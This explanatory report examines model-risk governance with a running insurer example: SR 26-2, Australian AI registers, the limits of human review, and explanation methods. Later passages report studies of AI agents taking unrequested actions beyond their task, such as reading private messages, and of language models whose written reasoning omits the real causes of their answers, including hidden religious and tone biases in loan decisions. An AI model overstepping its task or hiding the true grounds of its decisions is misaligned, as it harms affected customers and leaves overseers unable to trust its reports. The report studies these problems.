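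Banks can set minor models aside based on their materiality, meaning their purpose and business impact. Materiality also determines how closely banks should examine the remaining models. A bank considers a model's materiality when judging its inherent risk, which depends on factors such as the model's complexity and the quality of its data.

Judging models one at a time still misses the risk from the shared address database, so the guidance also describes assessing risk in aggregate. Two models that are immaterial individually can cause a material problem if they fail on the same day. Aggregate risk includes risk from interactions and dependencies among models, from common data, assumptions or methods, and from anything else that could harm several models at once.

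Regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people who can change the outcome. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. At the insurer, the data scientist who built the fraud check lacks the independence, and a junior analyst who finds the overlap between the two checks may lack the standing.

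A bank may never see the code, data or method behind a vendor's model. The principles still apply, and the bank is supposed to learn what it can about the model's design and development data, have someone validate the product, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank that uses any model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis and review its controls.

The guidance also describes a role for managers who cannot read a model. Managers whose business is affected by a model's outcomes may question its methods and assumptions, "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". A head of claims who notices that refusals of burst-pipe claims have doubled can ask why without understanding the model, and the builder should treat the question as useful evidence.

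Banks call their register of models a model inventory. It should contain enough information to understand the risks of each model and of the whole collection, but the guidance does not prescribe any fields.

### What changed from SR 11-7

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had been the standard since April 2011. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's comparison, lists the main changes:

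| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All | Mainly those with over 30 billion dollars in assets |
| Named role | Model owner | No such term |
| Regular review | Annual | No fixed interval |
| Board | Explicit expectations | No explicit expectations |
| Definition of a model | Inputs, processing and reported output | A complex quantitative method, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |

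Under the narrower definition, a rule such as "refuse any claim that arrives more than 60 days after the loss" would probably not count as a model. An owner who lists only models would therefore leave it out of the register, even though it might refuse more customers than the fraud check does.

SR 26-2 still calls for clear roles and "well-defined accountability", and it suggests that banks identify who is responsible for development, validation and monitoring. But a bank can assign someone to each of those activities and still have nobody who answers for the model's results.

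The guidance is not binding, so supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Each bank also has to decide for itself what controls to put on the generative and agentic AI that the guidance excludes.

### The argument over flexibility

Supporters of the change say the old regime made banks spend too much effort on models that hardly mattered. According to KPMG's *From Compliance to Value*, the teams that check models have had to handle a growing number of them on flat budgets, while colleagues saw the teams as a bottleneck. Suppose a bank has 400 models and enough staff for 400 short reviews a year. Under an annual rule, each model gets one short review. If the bank may choose, it can review the 40 most material models more thoroughly and only monitor the rest. KPMG also argues that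 SR 26-2 mostly formalises what well-run banks were already doing.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, partly agrees with this case. It argues that regulators were right to stop rigidly applying rules for conventional statistical models to language models, because this was slowing careful projects, but wrong to put nothing in their place. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in chains, each using the previous one's output as input, and a mistake can travel far along the chain before anyone sees it. The article closes by asking whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first.

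That is a good test, and a bank can pass it whatever the guidance requires. Under SR 26-2, a bank can still keep the title of model owner and review its most important models every year. The criticism applies most to banks that would appoint owners only if a regulator expected them to.

Some politicians want stricter rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks.

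Examiners are asking questions despite the gap in the guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

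The federal agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The statement appears in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new guidance. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have been issued by early December. The agencies are consulting separately on proposed guidance about third-party risk, which covers suppliers. They extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

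The OCC partly filled the gap on its own on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", now the US government's official term for ordinary AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). It ranks systems by what could go wrong and how much authority they have, not by how sophisticated they are, so a simple rule-based agent that can move money may rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. That ranking fits the insurer well and would make the 60-day rule visible again.

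Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework suggests banks may appoint "use-case owners" and keep a complete inventory, but creates no new expectations. The OCC also says it does not require banks to add up AI risk across the whole bank. This leniency is odd, because SR 26-2 treats aggregate assessment as sound practice for conventional models, and the evidence of shared errors among language models suggests that generative systems need it at least as much.

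### Australia's owners and registers

Australia's government made named owners compulsory a few months before the American regulators dropped theirs. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most national government departments and agencies. The agency's *Standard for accountability* describes the roles in detail.

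Each agency appoints one or more accountable officials, who answer for carrying out the policy as a whole. Every AI use that falls under the policy must also have an accountable use case owner. The owner registers the use, assesses its impact, monitors it regularly and repeats the assessment when necessary. Owners may delegate these tasks, and they need suitable skills or access to people who have them.

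The agency's register must contain at least 13 fields for each use:

- its name, reference number and description, including the business objective and any underlying product
- the type of AI, and whether the use is at the stage of discovery, operation or retirement
- how far the agency has applied the government's technical standard for AI
- the field of work and the pattern of use, from the government's standard categories
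- the owner's name and email address
- the reason the policy applies
- the risk rating before and after safeguards, and the date of the last impact assessment.

Register entries for high-risk uses must also give the dates of the last and next reviews. Agencies send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months and notify it when they decide to deploy a new high-risk use, though this does not block the project. The notice is meant to let the government see all of its high-risk uses together, which no single agency could do.

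These fields make it easy to find a system's owner, but much harder to spot a weakness that several systems share. The product's name is in the description, and no required field lists the data sources or the other systems that depend on the output. An insurer that copies the Australian list should add fields for the supplier, the model version, the main data sources, and the systems that feed into each system or use its output. It also has to look for unregistered tools, such as the browser extensions and personal accounts that American Banker's article mentions.

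The standard recommends that agencies consider splitting accountability between roles, for example between the business and technology areas. This makes sense when neither side can do the whole job. At the insurer, the head of claims knows the consequences of a wrong refusal, and the head of IT knows when the supplier is about to change the model. But each may assume the other is watching the error rate. If the register names two people for a system, it should therefore state which duties belong to each and who decides when they disagree about pausing it.

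It is hard to judge how far agencies have complied, but the Department of Social Services published a detailed table in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* of 22 January 2026. The department counted itself compliant with three of eight mandatory requirements: publishing the statement, appointing an accountable official and training staff. It listed use case owners and the register as "in development", both due on 1 December 2026. It had approved a governance structure but was still building it. The department also said that it did not use AI for decision-making or administrative action, so its slow start is weak evidence about agencies where the stakes are higher.

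### What a report across systems should show

A register shows what the organisation has, but managers also need to know what happened last month. A report for the insurer's four systems might look like this:

| | Claims system | Fraud check | Invoice reader | Complaints assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved role | Pay or refuse claims | Flag claims for a closer look | Read amounts from invoices | Summarise complaints |
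| Role now | Unchanged | Staff refuse nearly every flagged claim | Also feeds the fraud check | Also ranks complaints by urgency |
| Decisions or outputs | 8,000 | 400 flags | 9,000 | 600 |
| Estimated errors | 240 | 320 honest claims flagged | 180 | Not measured |
| Overrides by staff | 20, after complaints | 12 | 35 | None |
| Complaints upheld | 20 | 25 | None | None |
| Incidents | None | None | Four-hour outage | Four-hour outage |
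| Changes | None | None | New model version | New model version |
| Shared dependencies | Customer database, invoice reader | Customer database, invoice reader | Supplier X | Supplier X |

The fraud check is the most urgent problem here, although, as its builder promised, one in five of the claims it flags is fraudulent. Of the 400 claims it flagged, 320 were honest, but staff cleared only 12, so at least 308 honest customers were refused. At 1,500 euros each, they lost 462,000 euros in a month, two and a half times the cost of all the claims system's errors. The problem becomes visible when a report shows the model's accuracy and the number of overrides together, because neither figure reveals it alone.

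The invoice reader has no upheld complaints because customers do not know it exists. When it misreads an amount, the customer complains about the claims decision, and the error counts against another manager. Auditors should record where each error began as well as where it was noticed.

Looking at the systems together can also reveal a change too small to see in any one of them. Suppose four smaller systems use the same supplier, each normally has a 3% error rate, and adjusters audit 200 decisions a month from each. After a supplier's update, every audit finds ten errors instead of the usual six. That 5% error rate is below the 6.6% limit on each system's control chart, so no owner gets an alarm. Together, though, the audits found 40 errors in 800 decisions, when 24 would be normal and the upper limit is between 38 and 39. The insurer should name a person to watch each important supplier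 and shared database and to combine the audit results, since no single process owner will.

A board needs a shorter version. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that internal reports may include material uses and their owners, significant changes, incidents, customer compensation, and concentrations (heavy reliance on one supplier or model). The list is sensible, but a board could receive all of it without learning that the fraud check now decides claims.

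Erpenbach argues that boards need to know which decisions an AI system now shapes and who relies on it. Reports on AI tend to leave this out and describe the system as the company bought or reviewed it, with the model's name, provider, training data and safeguards. Without the missing information, the people who answer for a decision may be answering for a system that no longer does the job they approved. She proposes a "functional continuity review", a regular check that the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as when it was signed off. A major update, a change of provider or a new connection to another tool could each be a reason to reconsider the approval.

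Erpenbach offers no cases or data, but her description fits the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied, where the decision tended to shift to the software while the manager stayed formally responsible. If the insurer had 40 systems that each changed once a month, and approved every change, it would face 480 approvals a year and would soon grant them without proper review. It could instead reopen an approval only when an update changes the results on stored claims, when the system gains a new power or data source, or when another team starts to use its output. Of the systems in the table, the fraud check, the invoice reader and the complaints assistant would then need new reviews, but the claims system would not.

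## Can human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The insurer's fraud check already had human reviewers, but they cleared at most 12 of the 320 honest claims it flagged in a month, correcting less than 4% of these mistakes.

Human reviewers can approve every decision before it takes effect, review only selected cases, such as large claims or those where the system's confidence is low, or supervise the process as a whole. Supervisors monitor audits and complaints rather than individual decisions, and change a threshold or stop the system when these show a problem. A reviewer who approves claims one at a time may notice a forged invoice, but if burst-pipe claims are split among ten reviewers, each will struggle to see that the system gets all of them wrong. A supervisor can find that pattern in the audits, though only after some customers have received wrong decisions.

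### Checking everything can double the errors

Having reviewers approve every case can increase the number of errors if they also overturn correct decisions. Suppose the insurer's system makes 240 errors in 8,000 claims, and reviewers catch half of those errors but wrongly overturn 5% of the correct decisions. If they check every claim, they correct 120 errors but introduce 388 new ones among the 7,760 correct decisions, raising the total from 240 to 508.

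| Claims checked | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left in all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| All 8,000 | 240 | 120 | 388 | 508 |
| 800 at random | 24 | 12 | 39 | 267 |
| The 800 refusals | 80 | 40 | 36 | 236 |
| The 800 least confident | 160 | 80 | 32 | 192 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if the error rate among the claims checked exceeds *w*/(*c* + *w*), where *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* is the share of correct decisions they overturn. Here that threshold is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. The system's error rate is 3% overall, but 20% among the 800 claims where its confidence was lowest.

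The fall to 192 therefore assumes that the system's confidence discriminates well between right and wrong decisions, because the tenth of claims sent for review has to contain two-thirds of the errors. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, if confidence carries no further information within the reviewed and unreviewed groups. In the Princeton tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 on airline customer service. With confidence figures that poor, the insurer would do little better than reviewing claims at random, and would have more errors than with no review. The 800 reviewed claims need to contain at least 73 errors for the review not to increase the total, so the head of claims should have adjusters test a few hundred low-confidence claims before building a review process around them.

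The number of errors also doesn't show how much they cost. Checking the 800 refusals barely changes the number of errors, but it replaces 40 wrong refusals at 1,500 euros each with 36 wrong payments at 400 euros each. That saves 45,600 euros a month, or 29,600 after paying for the checks. But checking all 8,000 claims turns 352 correct payments into wrong refusals, and the monthly cost of errors rises from 184,000 euros to about 634,000.

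### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On decision tasks, the gap with the better of the two was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

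The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54), but where people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). In one set of experiments, people used an AI that was 73% accurate to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. With its help, their accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews, which was still worse than the AI alone, and from 81% to 90% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

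Newer models have not changed this pattern much. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. When a vendor reports that staff do better with its tool than without it, an owner should ask how well the tool does without staff.

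*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating the two rates in the insurer's calculation. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the model alone was right 87.5% of the time, and that the physicians ended up with the right answer in about 34% of the cases where the model was wrong and with a wrong answer in about 10% of the cases where it was right. At those rates, checking the insurer's 800 lowest-confidence claims would raise the total from 240 errors to about 253. Adjusters may well do better on claims than physicians did on exam questions, but the head of claims can't assume the calculation's rates of 50%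 and 5%.

Another experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), used questions from the American law school admission test. With the most helpful form of support, participants corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 10.8% of its right ones. Human review did improve on the AI here, because the AI was wrong 40% of the time, which left many errors to correct. Experiments like this probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, since it is easier to stay alert when four answers in ten are wrong than when three in 100 are.

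Approving an agent's actions one by one has similar limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of those seven. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since nearly nine in ten allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But they also allowed about a third of the other unrequested actions, such as reading private messages.

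Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance and let through even more, about 60%. Their rules mostly told the agent to ask first, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. People reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so a reviewer's sense of control is poor evidence that the review works.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a biased system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one from each pair, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well at adding numbers or repaid more money. Some participants decided alone, some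 had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the biased model as readily as the fair one. Without AI they favoured women, with the fair model they showed no preference, and with the biased one they favoured men. They often disagreed with the model, but not in the cases where disagreeing would have removed the bias. Even when the gap in grades was wide, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

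### Automation bias, time and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for other information. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an adjuster pays a forged invoice that the fraud check passed. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when staff refuse an honest customer because the system flagged them. Experts show this bias too, and it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

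Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. A reviewer who has found no errors in 97 of 100 claims has some reason to check the next one less closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were in a hurry.

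Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a hidden defect, and sometimes it had a defect that visibly made a test fail. Participants readily found the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident. Some had checked the code, but only in general ways that could not reveal the defect. Longer records of the agent's work don't necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

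Most of a claims system's mistakes are hidden from reviewers, because a refusal letter with a false reason reads much like one with a true reason. The insurer can catch some of them with simple software, for instance a check that flags any payment that differs from the invoice total.

A heavy workload makes mistakes harder to catch. Two full-time reviewers, with about 320 hours a month between them, can spend about 24 minutes on each claim if they receive 800 a month, but only about 2.4 minutes if they receive 8,000. Reviewers who face too many requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and computer files. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect.

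"Approval fatigue" is companies' term for the habit of approving requests without reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability. One remedy is to ask for approval less often. OpenAI's Operator agent, for example, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk operations.

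### Does oversight make bad systems respectable?

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did override their risk scores, but often to detain people whom the system had recommended for release. Second, the promise of human review therefore gives false reassurance, so agencies adopt faulty systems that they would otherwise have had to repair or abandon, and front-line staff take the blame.

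The same could happen at the insurer. Suppose the board learns that one refusal in ten is wrong, and the head of claims responds by having a person approve every refusal. If the reviewers behave like those at the fraud check, customers will still get almost all of the wrong refusals, but the board will have stopped asking about them.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. They argue that a person can reliably reduce risk under four conditions:

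- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects. Recruiters who cannot correct a score or a ranking have too little of it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation and the available remedies. The fraud team may not know that four flags in five are wrong.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide freely and stay attentive. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
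- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. A bonus for refusing claims would work against that.

These conditions help explain why a review fails, but they don't show how often organisations meet them. They are also hard to test. The physicians could change their answers, had relevant training and presumably wanted to be right, yet they missed most of the model's errors. Saying that the physicians lacked epistemic access in those cases explains the failure only after it has happened.

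Part of the disagreement is about what oversight means. Green means a person's judgement when the system produces a particular decision, while Sterz and colleagues also include reversing decisions later and adjusting the system's settings. A head of claims who raises a threshold after a bad audit is exercising oversight under this broader definition, but most of Green's evidence is not about that kind of supervision.

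For case-by-case review, the experiments support Green's view that agencies should have to show evidence that the planned oversight works before using a system. Green also wants them to justify each system in writing and obtain public approval first. Walter (2023) likewise recommends using human overseers only where they have proved effective in the case at hand. Public approval doesn't apply to a private insurer, but the head of claims can still demand evidence that review works before counting it as a safeguard.

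### Designing a review that can fail its own test

Having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer can reduce automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Deciding first does not eliminate the bias, however. Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer first, and when a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. When a cited source seemed to support the wrong answer, this happened in 15 of 23 cases.

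The insurer could go further and never show reviewers the system's answer, with a second adjuster settling any disagreement between the reviewer and the system. After an ordinary review, 112 (14%) of the 800 claims the system is least confident about would still be wrong. Having staff decide these claims from scratch would therefore be better, even without the second adjuster, if they got fewer than 14% wrong. Staff get 2% of all claims wrong when they work this way, so there is a good chance they would stay below 14% on these claims, even though they are harder.

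For decisions with more than two possible answers, Sterz and colleagues describe a compromise in which the system proposes a shortlist that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the list. On some tasks, this gives better results than having the person choose from all the possible answers.

A company can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting errors. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), an experiment on how people check AI answers, planted errors in seven of 15 answers. A claims department would plant them in a much smaller share of claims, so that reviewers don't come to expect them. It could slip 40 old claims with known wrong decisions into a month's queue, and make sure none of those decisions reaches a customer. If reviewers catch 20, their true catch rate is probably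 between 35% and 65%. The queue also needs old claims with known correct decisions, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

Planted errors cover only known kinds of mistake. Random audits can find others, provided that the auditors see neither the system's answer nor the reviewer's. Auditors disagree too. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases and agreed on 83% of them, but their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.36. This is a reason to have two auditors check at least part of the sample, as in the test before launch.

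Override rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. In the insurer's example, reviewers who check all 8,000 claims overturn 6% of them, and 24% of those changes are right. Reviewers who check only the 800 claims with the lowest confidence overturn 14%, and 71% of those changes are right. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent overriding as a sign of meaningful oversight, because people's overrides often make decisions worse.

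A very low rate can still be a warning, as it was with the fraud check. To find out whether overrides help, the insurer can have another adjuster decide the same claims without seeing the system's answer or the first adjuster's. This would cost 2,240 euros for the 112 overrides among the claims where the system's confidence was lowest.

### How small firms check

Many owners have no audit team. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, including 12 owners or founders. The study appeared in October 2026, but the interviews took place between July and October 2023, so complaints about the tools are out of date. The participants were mostly checking drafts for clients, not automated decisions. The study shows what people do when they are answerable for the result, but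 it does not measure how many mistakes they caught.

Abdulhamid and colleagues call this checking "release work". At a Kenyan law firm, a partner told staff to treat AI output only as a starting point and go back to the statutes. The firm's librarian used the official gazette and the government printers to check whether Parliament had changed the law. A sales manager who followed the links in an AI answer found that the pages did not exist, and had to research the claims again to defend them. Rereading the drafts would not have revealed an outdated law or a missing source.

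A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the answers. This takes less work than checking the sources. But Kim and colleagues found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some participants also decided in advance what they would not hand over to AI. The head of research at a printing company used it for analysis but would never let it make financial decisions alone. A trainer in the power industry advised against using AI outside one's own field, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check". A head of claims who knows little about roofing has the same problem with a roofer's invoice. Asking another roofer whether the price is normal might help, but rereading the system's summary won't.

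## What can an explanation tell an owner?

An adjuster who can't judge a plumber's invoice might hope the system will explain its answer. How much an explanation helps depends on what the adjuster, or the head of claims, wants to find out.

Suppose a customer claims 1,200 euros for a burst pipe. The model puts the chance that the claim is valid at 0.15, the insurer's rule refuses anything below 0.21, and a refusal letter goes out. When the customer complains, the head of claims may want to know:

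- why the model gave this claim a score of 0.15
- how the model treats claims in general
- why the insurer was justified in refusing this one.

The model builder can trace the score to an invoice well above the usual price for such a repair and a policy bought only three weeks earlier. Even if that explanation is complete and accurate, it doesn't justify refusing the claim. The pipe burst on a Sunday night, when plumbers charge more, and the policy covers emergency repairs from the first day. If the score is well calibrated, 15 of every 100 customers who get it have valid claims, and the explanation can't show whether this customer is one of them. The insurer needs a ground in the policy for refusing the claim and evidence that it applied to this pipe, whatever right to an explanation the law gives the customer. The head of claims also has to defend letting software refuse such claims without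 a check.

### Explaining one score

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts, or features, that went into it. A common version uses Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose only two facts about the pipe claim matter, and the model gives these scores:

| | Established policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 0.85 | 0.75 |
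| High invoice | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Together, the high invoice and the new policy lower the score by 0.70, from 0.85 to 0.15. The share of each depends on which comes first. If the analyst adds the high invoice first, it lowers the score by 0.20, and the new policy then lowers it by another 0.50. In the opposite order, the new policy lowers it by 0.10 and the high invoice by 0.60. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

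- High invoice: (0.20 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.40
- New policy: (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30

The two values add up to the full drop of 0.70. With 20 features there are more than two billion billion possible orders, so software usually estimates the values.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the decision. The pipe claim would have scored 0.75 with an ordinary invoice and 0.65 with an established policy, so either change would have prevented the refusal. Customers may find this easier to use than a list of contributions, provided they can make the change. They can't make a policy older, and telling claimants that a cheaper invoice would have passed invites some of them to forge one. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) adds that plausible counterfactuals are hard to find, and that many tools use crude approximations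 or return the nearest training case with the opposite result.

### Different explanations of the same decision

Two correct explanations of one refusal can give different main reasons, depending on the comparison the builder chooses. The Shapley calculation compared the pipe claim with one that had an ordinary invoice and an established policy. If the builder instead compares it with ordinary claims from other new customers, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.15, and the invoice accounts for the whole drop. If the builder compares it with expensive claims from established customers, the score falls from 0.65 to 0.15, and the new policy accounts for the whole drop. When a report prints only "main reason: invoice", the owner can't see which comparison the builder used.

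Some methods can also be unstable. LIME, for example, explains a case by creating random variations of it, recording how the model scores them, and fitting a simple formula to the results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* (Mehdiyev and Fettke, 2020) cites research that found LIME and similar methods, including one based on Shapley values, to be unstable, especially when they explain neural networks. An owner can check for this by asking the builder to explain the same 50 refusals twice with each of two methods. If the main reason often changes, it should not go into a letter to a customer.

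### Summaries of the whole model

Mehdiyev and Fettke argue that process owners and front-line experts need different explanations. An adjuster who has to justify one refusal needs a local explanation, which covers that case. A process owner makes decisions about the whole process, so a global explanation of how the model behaves across all cases is more useful. This proposal is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, but it fits the head of claims, who cannot study 800 refusals a month and has to answer for any pattern in them.

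Partial dependence, a global method, sets a feature to the same value in every claim, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the scores. If 5% of claims come from new customers, the scores in the table average 0.845 with ordinary invoices and 0.625 with high ones. A high invoice lowers the score by 0.22 on average. This average does not show that the drop is 0.60 for new customers, so the owner should ask for separate results for the groups that matter.

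Another method is the global surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. It might be a short decision tree that staff can read as a set of rules. The builder has to report how closely it matches the original. If a tree agrees with the insurer's system on 92% of 8,000 claims, its rules wrongly describe how the system decided the other 640.

A global summary is most useful alongside audit results. Suppose the tree shows that 120 of the 800 monthly refusals combine a new policy with a high invoice, and adjusters find that 36 of these (30%) are wrong, compared with about 6% of the other refusals. Having staff check the 120 would cost 2,400 euros a month, and correcting even half of the 36 errors would save customers 27,000 euros. The head of claims can introduce these checks without knowing how the model calculates a score.

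### Who has used explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations and found that explanations were used mainly by engineers who wanted to debug their own models. For instance, an engineer might discover that a model relies on a feature that makes no sense, and remove that feature. Some loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators also saw explanations, but customers rarely did.

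None of the interviewees reported deploying global explanations, the kind a process owner mostly needs. The study concentrated on local methods, so it may have missed global ones, and it is too old to show what companies do now. The reasons it gives for keeping explanations from customers still make sense. Explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern, and some could reveal private data. One researcher said that senior managers had pushed for explanations, which were sometimes produced only as a formality.

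Language models have since made explanations much easier to produce, because they can write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 research papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model worked. The proportion was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35.

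### Reasons that a language model writes

Barez and colleagues call written reasoning faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. The reasoning does not have to list every calculation.

Researchers can test this by planting a hint in a question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), also summarising research from 2025, gives a figure below 20% for models trained to reason. Both named models date from early 2025, so none of these figures is a safe estimate for current models.

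Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer is no more reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying digits. Researchers who traced its internal calculations found that it had partly used a shortcut, similar to looking up the sum of two numbers near 36 and 60.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, but also work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A model's steps in a complicated payout calculation are therefore probably more informative than its paragraph on whether a claimant seems honest.

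Loan decisions are closer to the insurer's. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. An AI model proposed factors that might matter, and software then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers counted how often the decision changed in each direction. They flagged a factor if one direction was more common than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

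All seven models had such unstated factors. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning was that the applicant's debts were too high in one version and that creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application used a formal tone.

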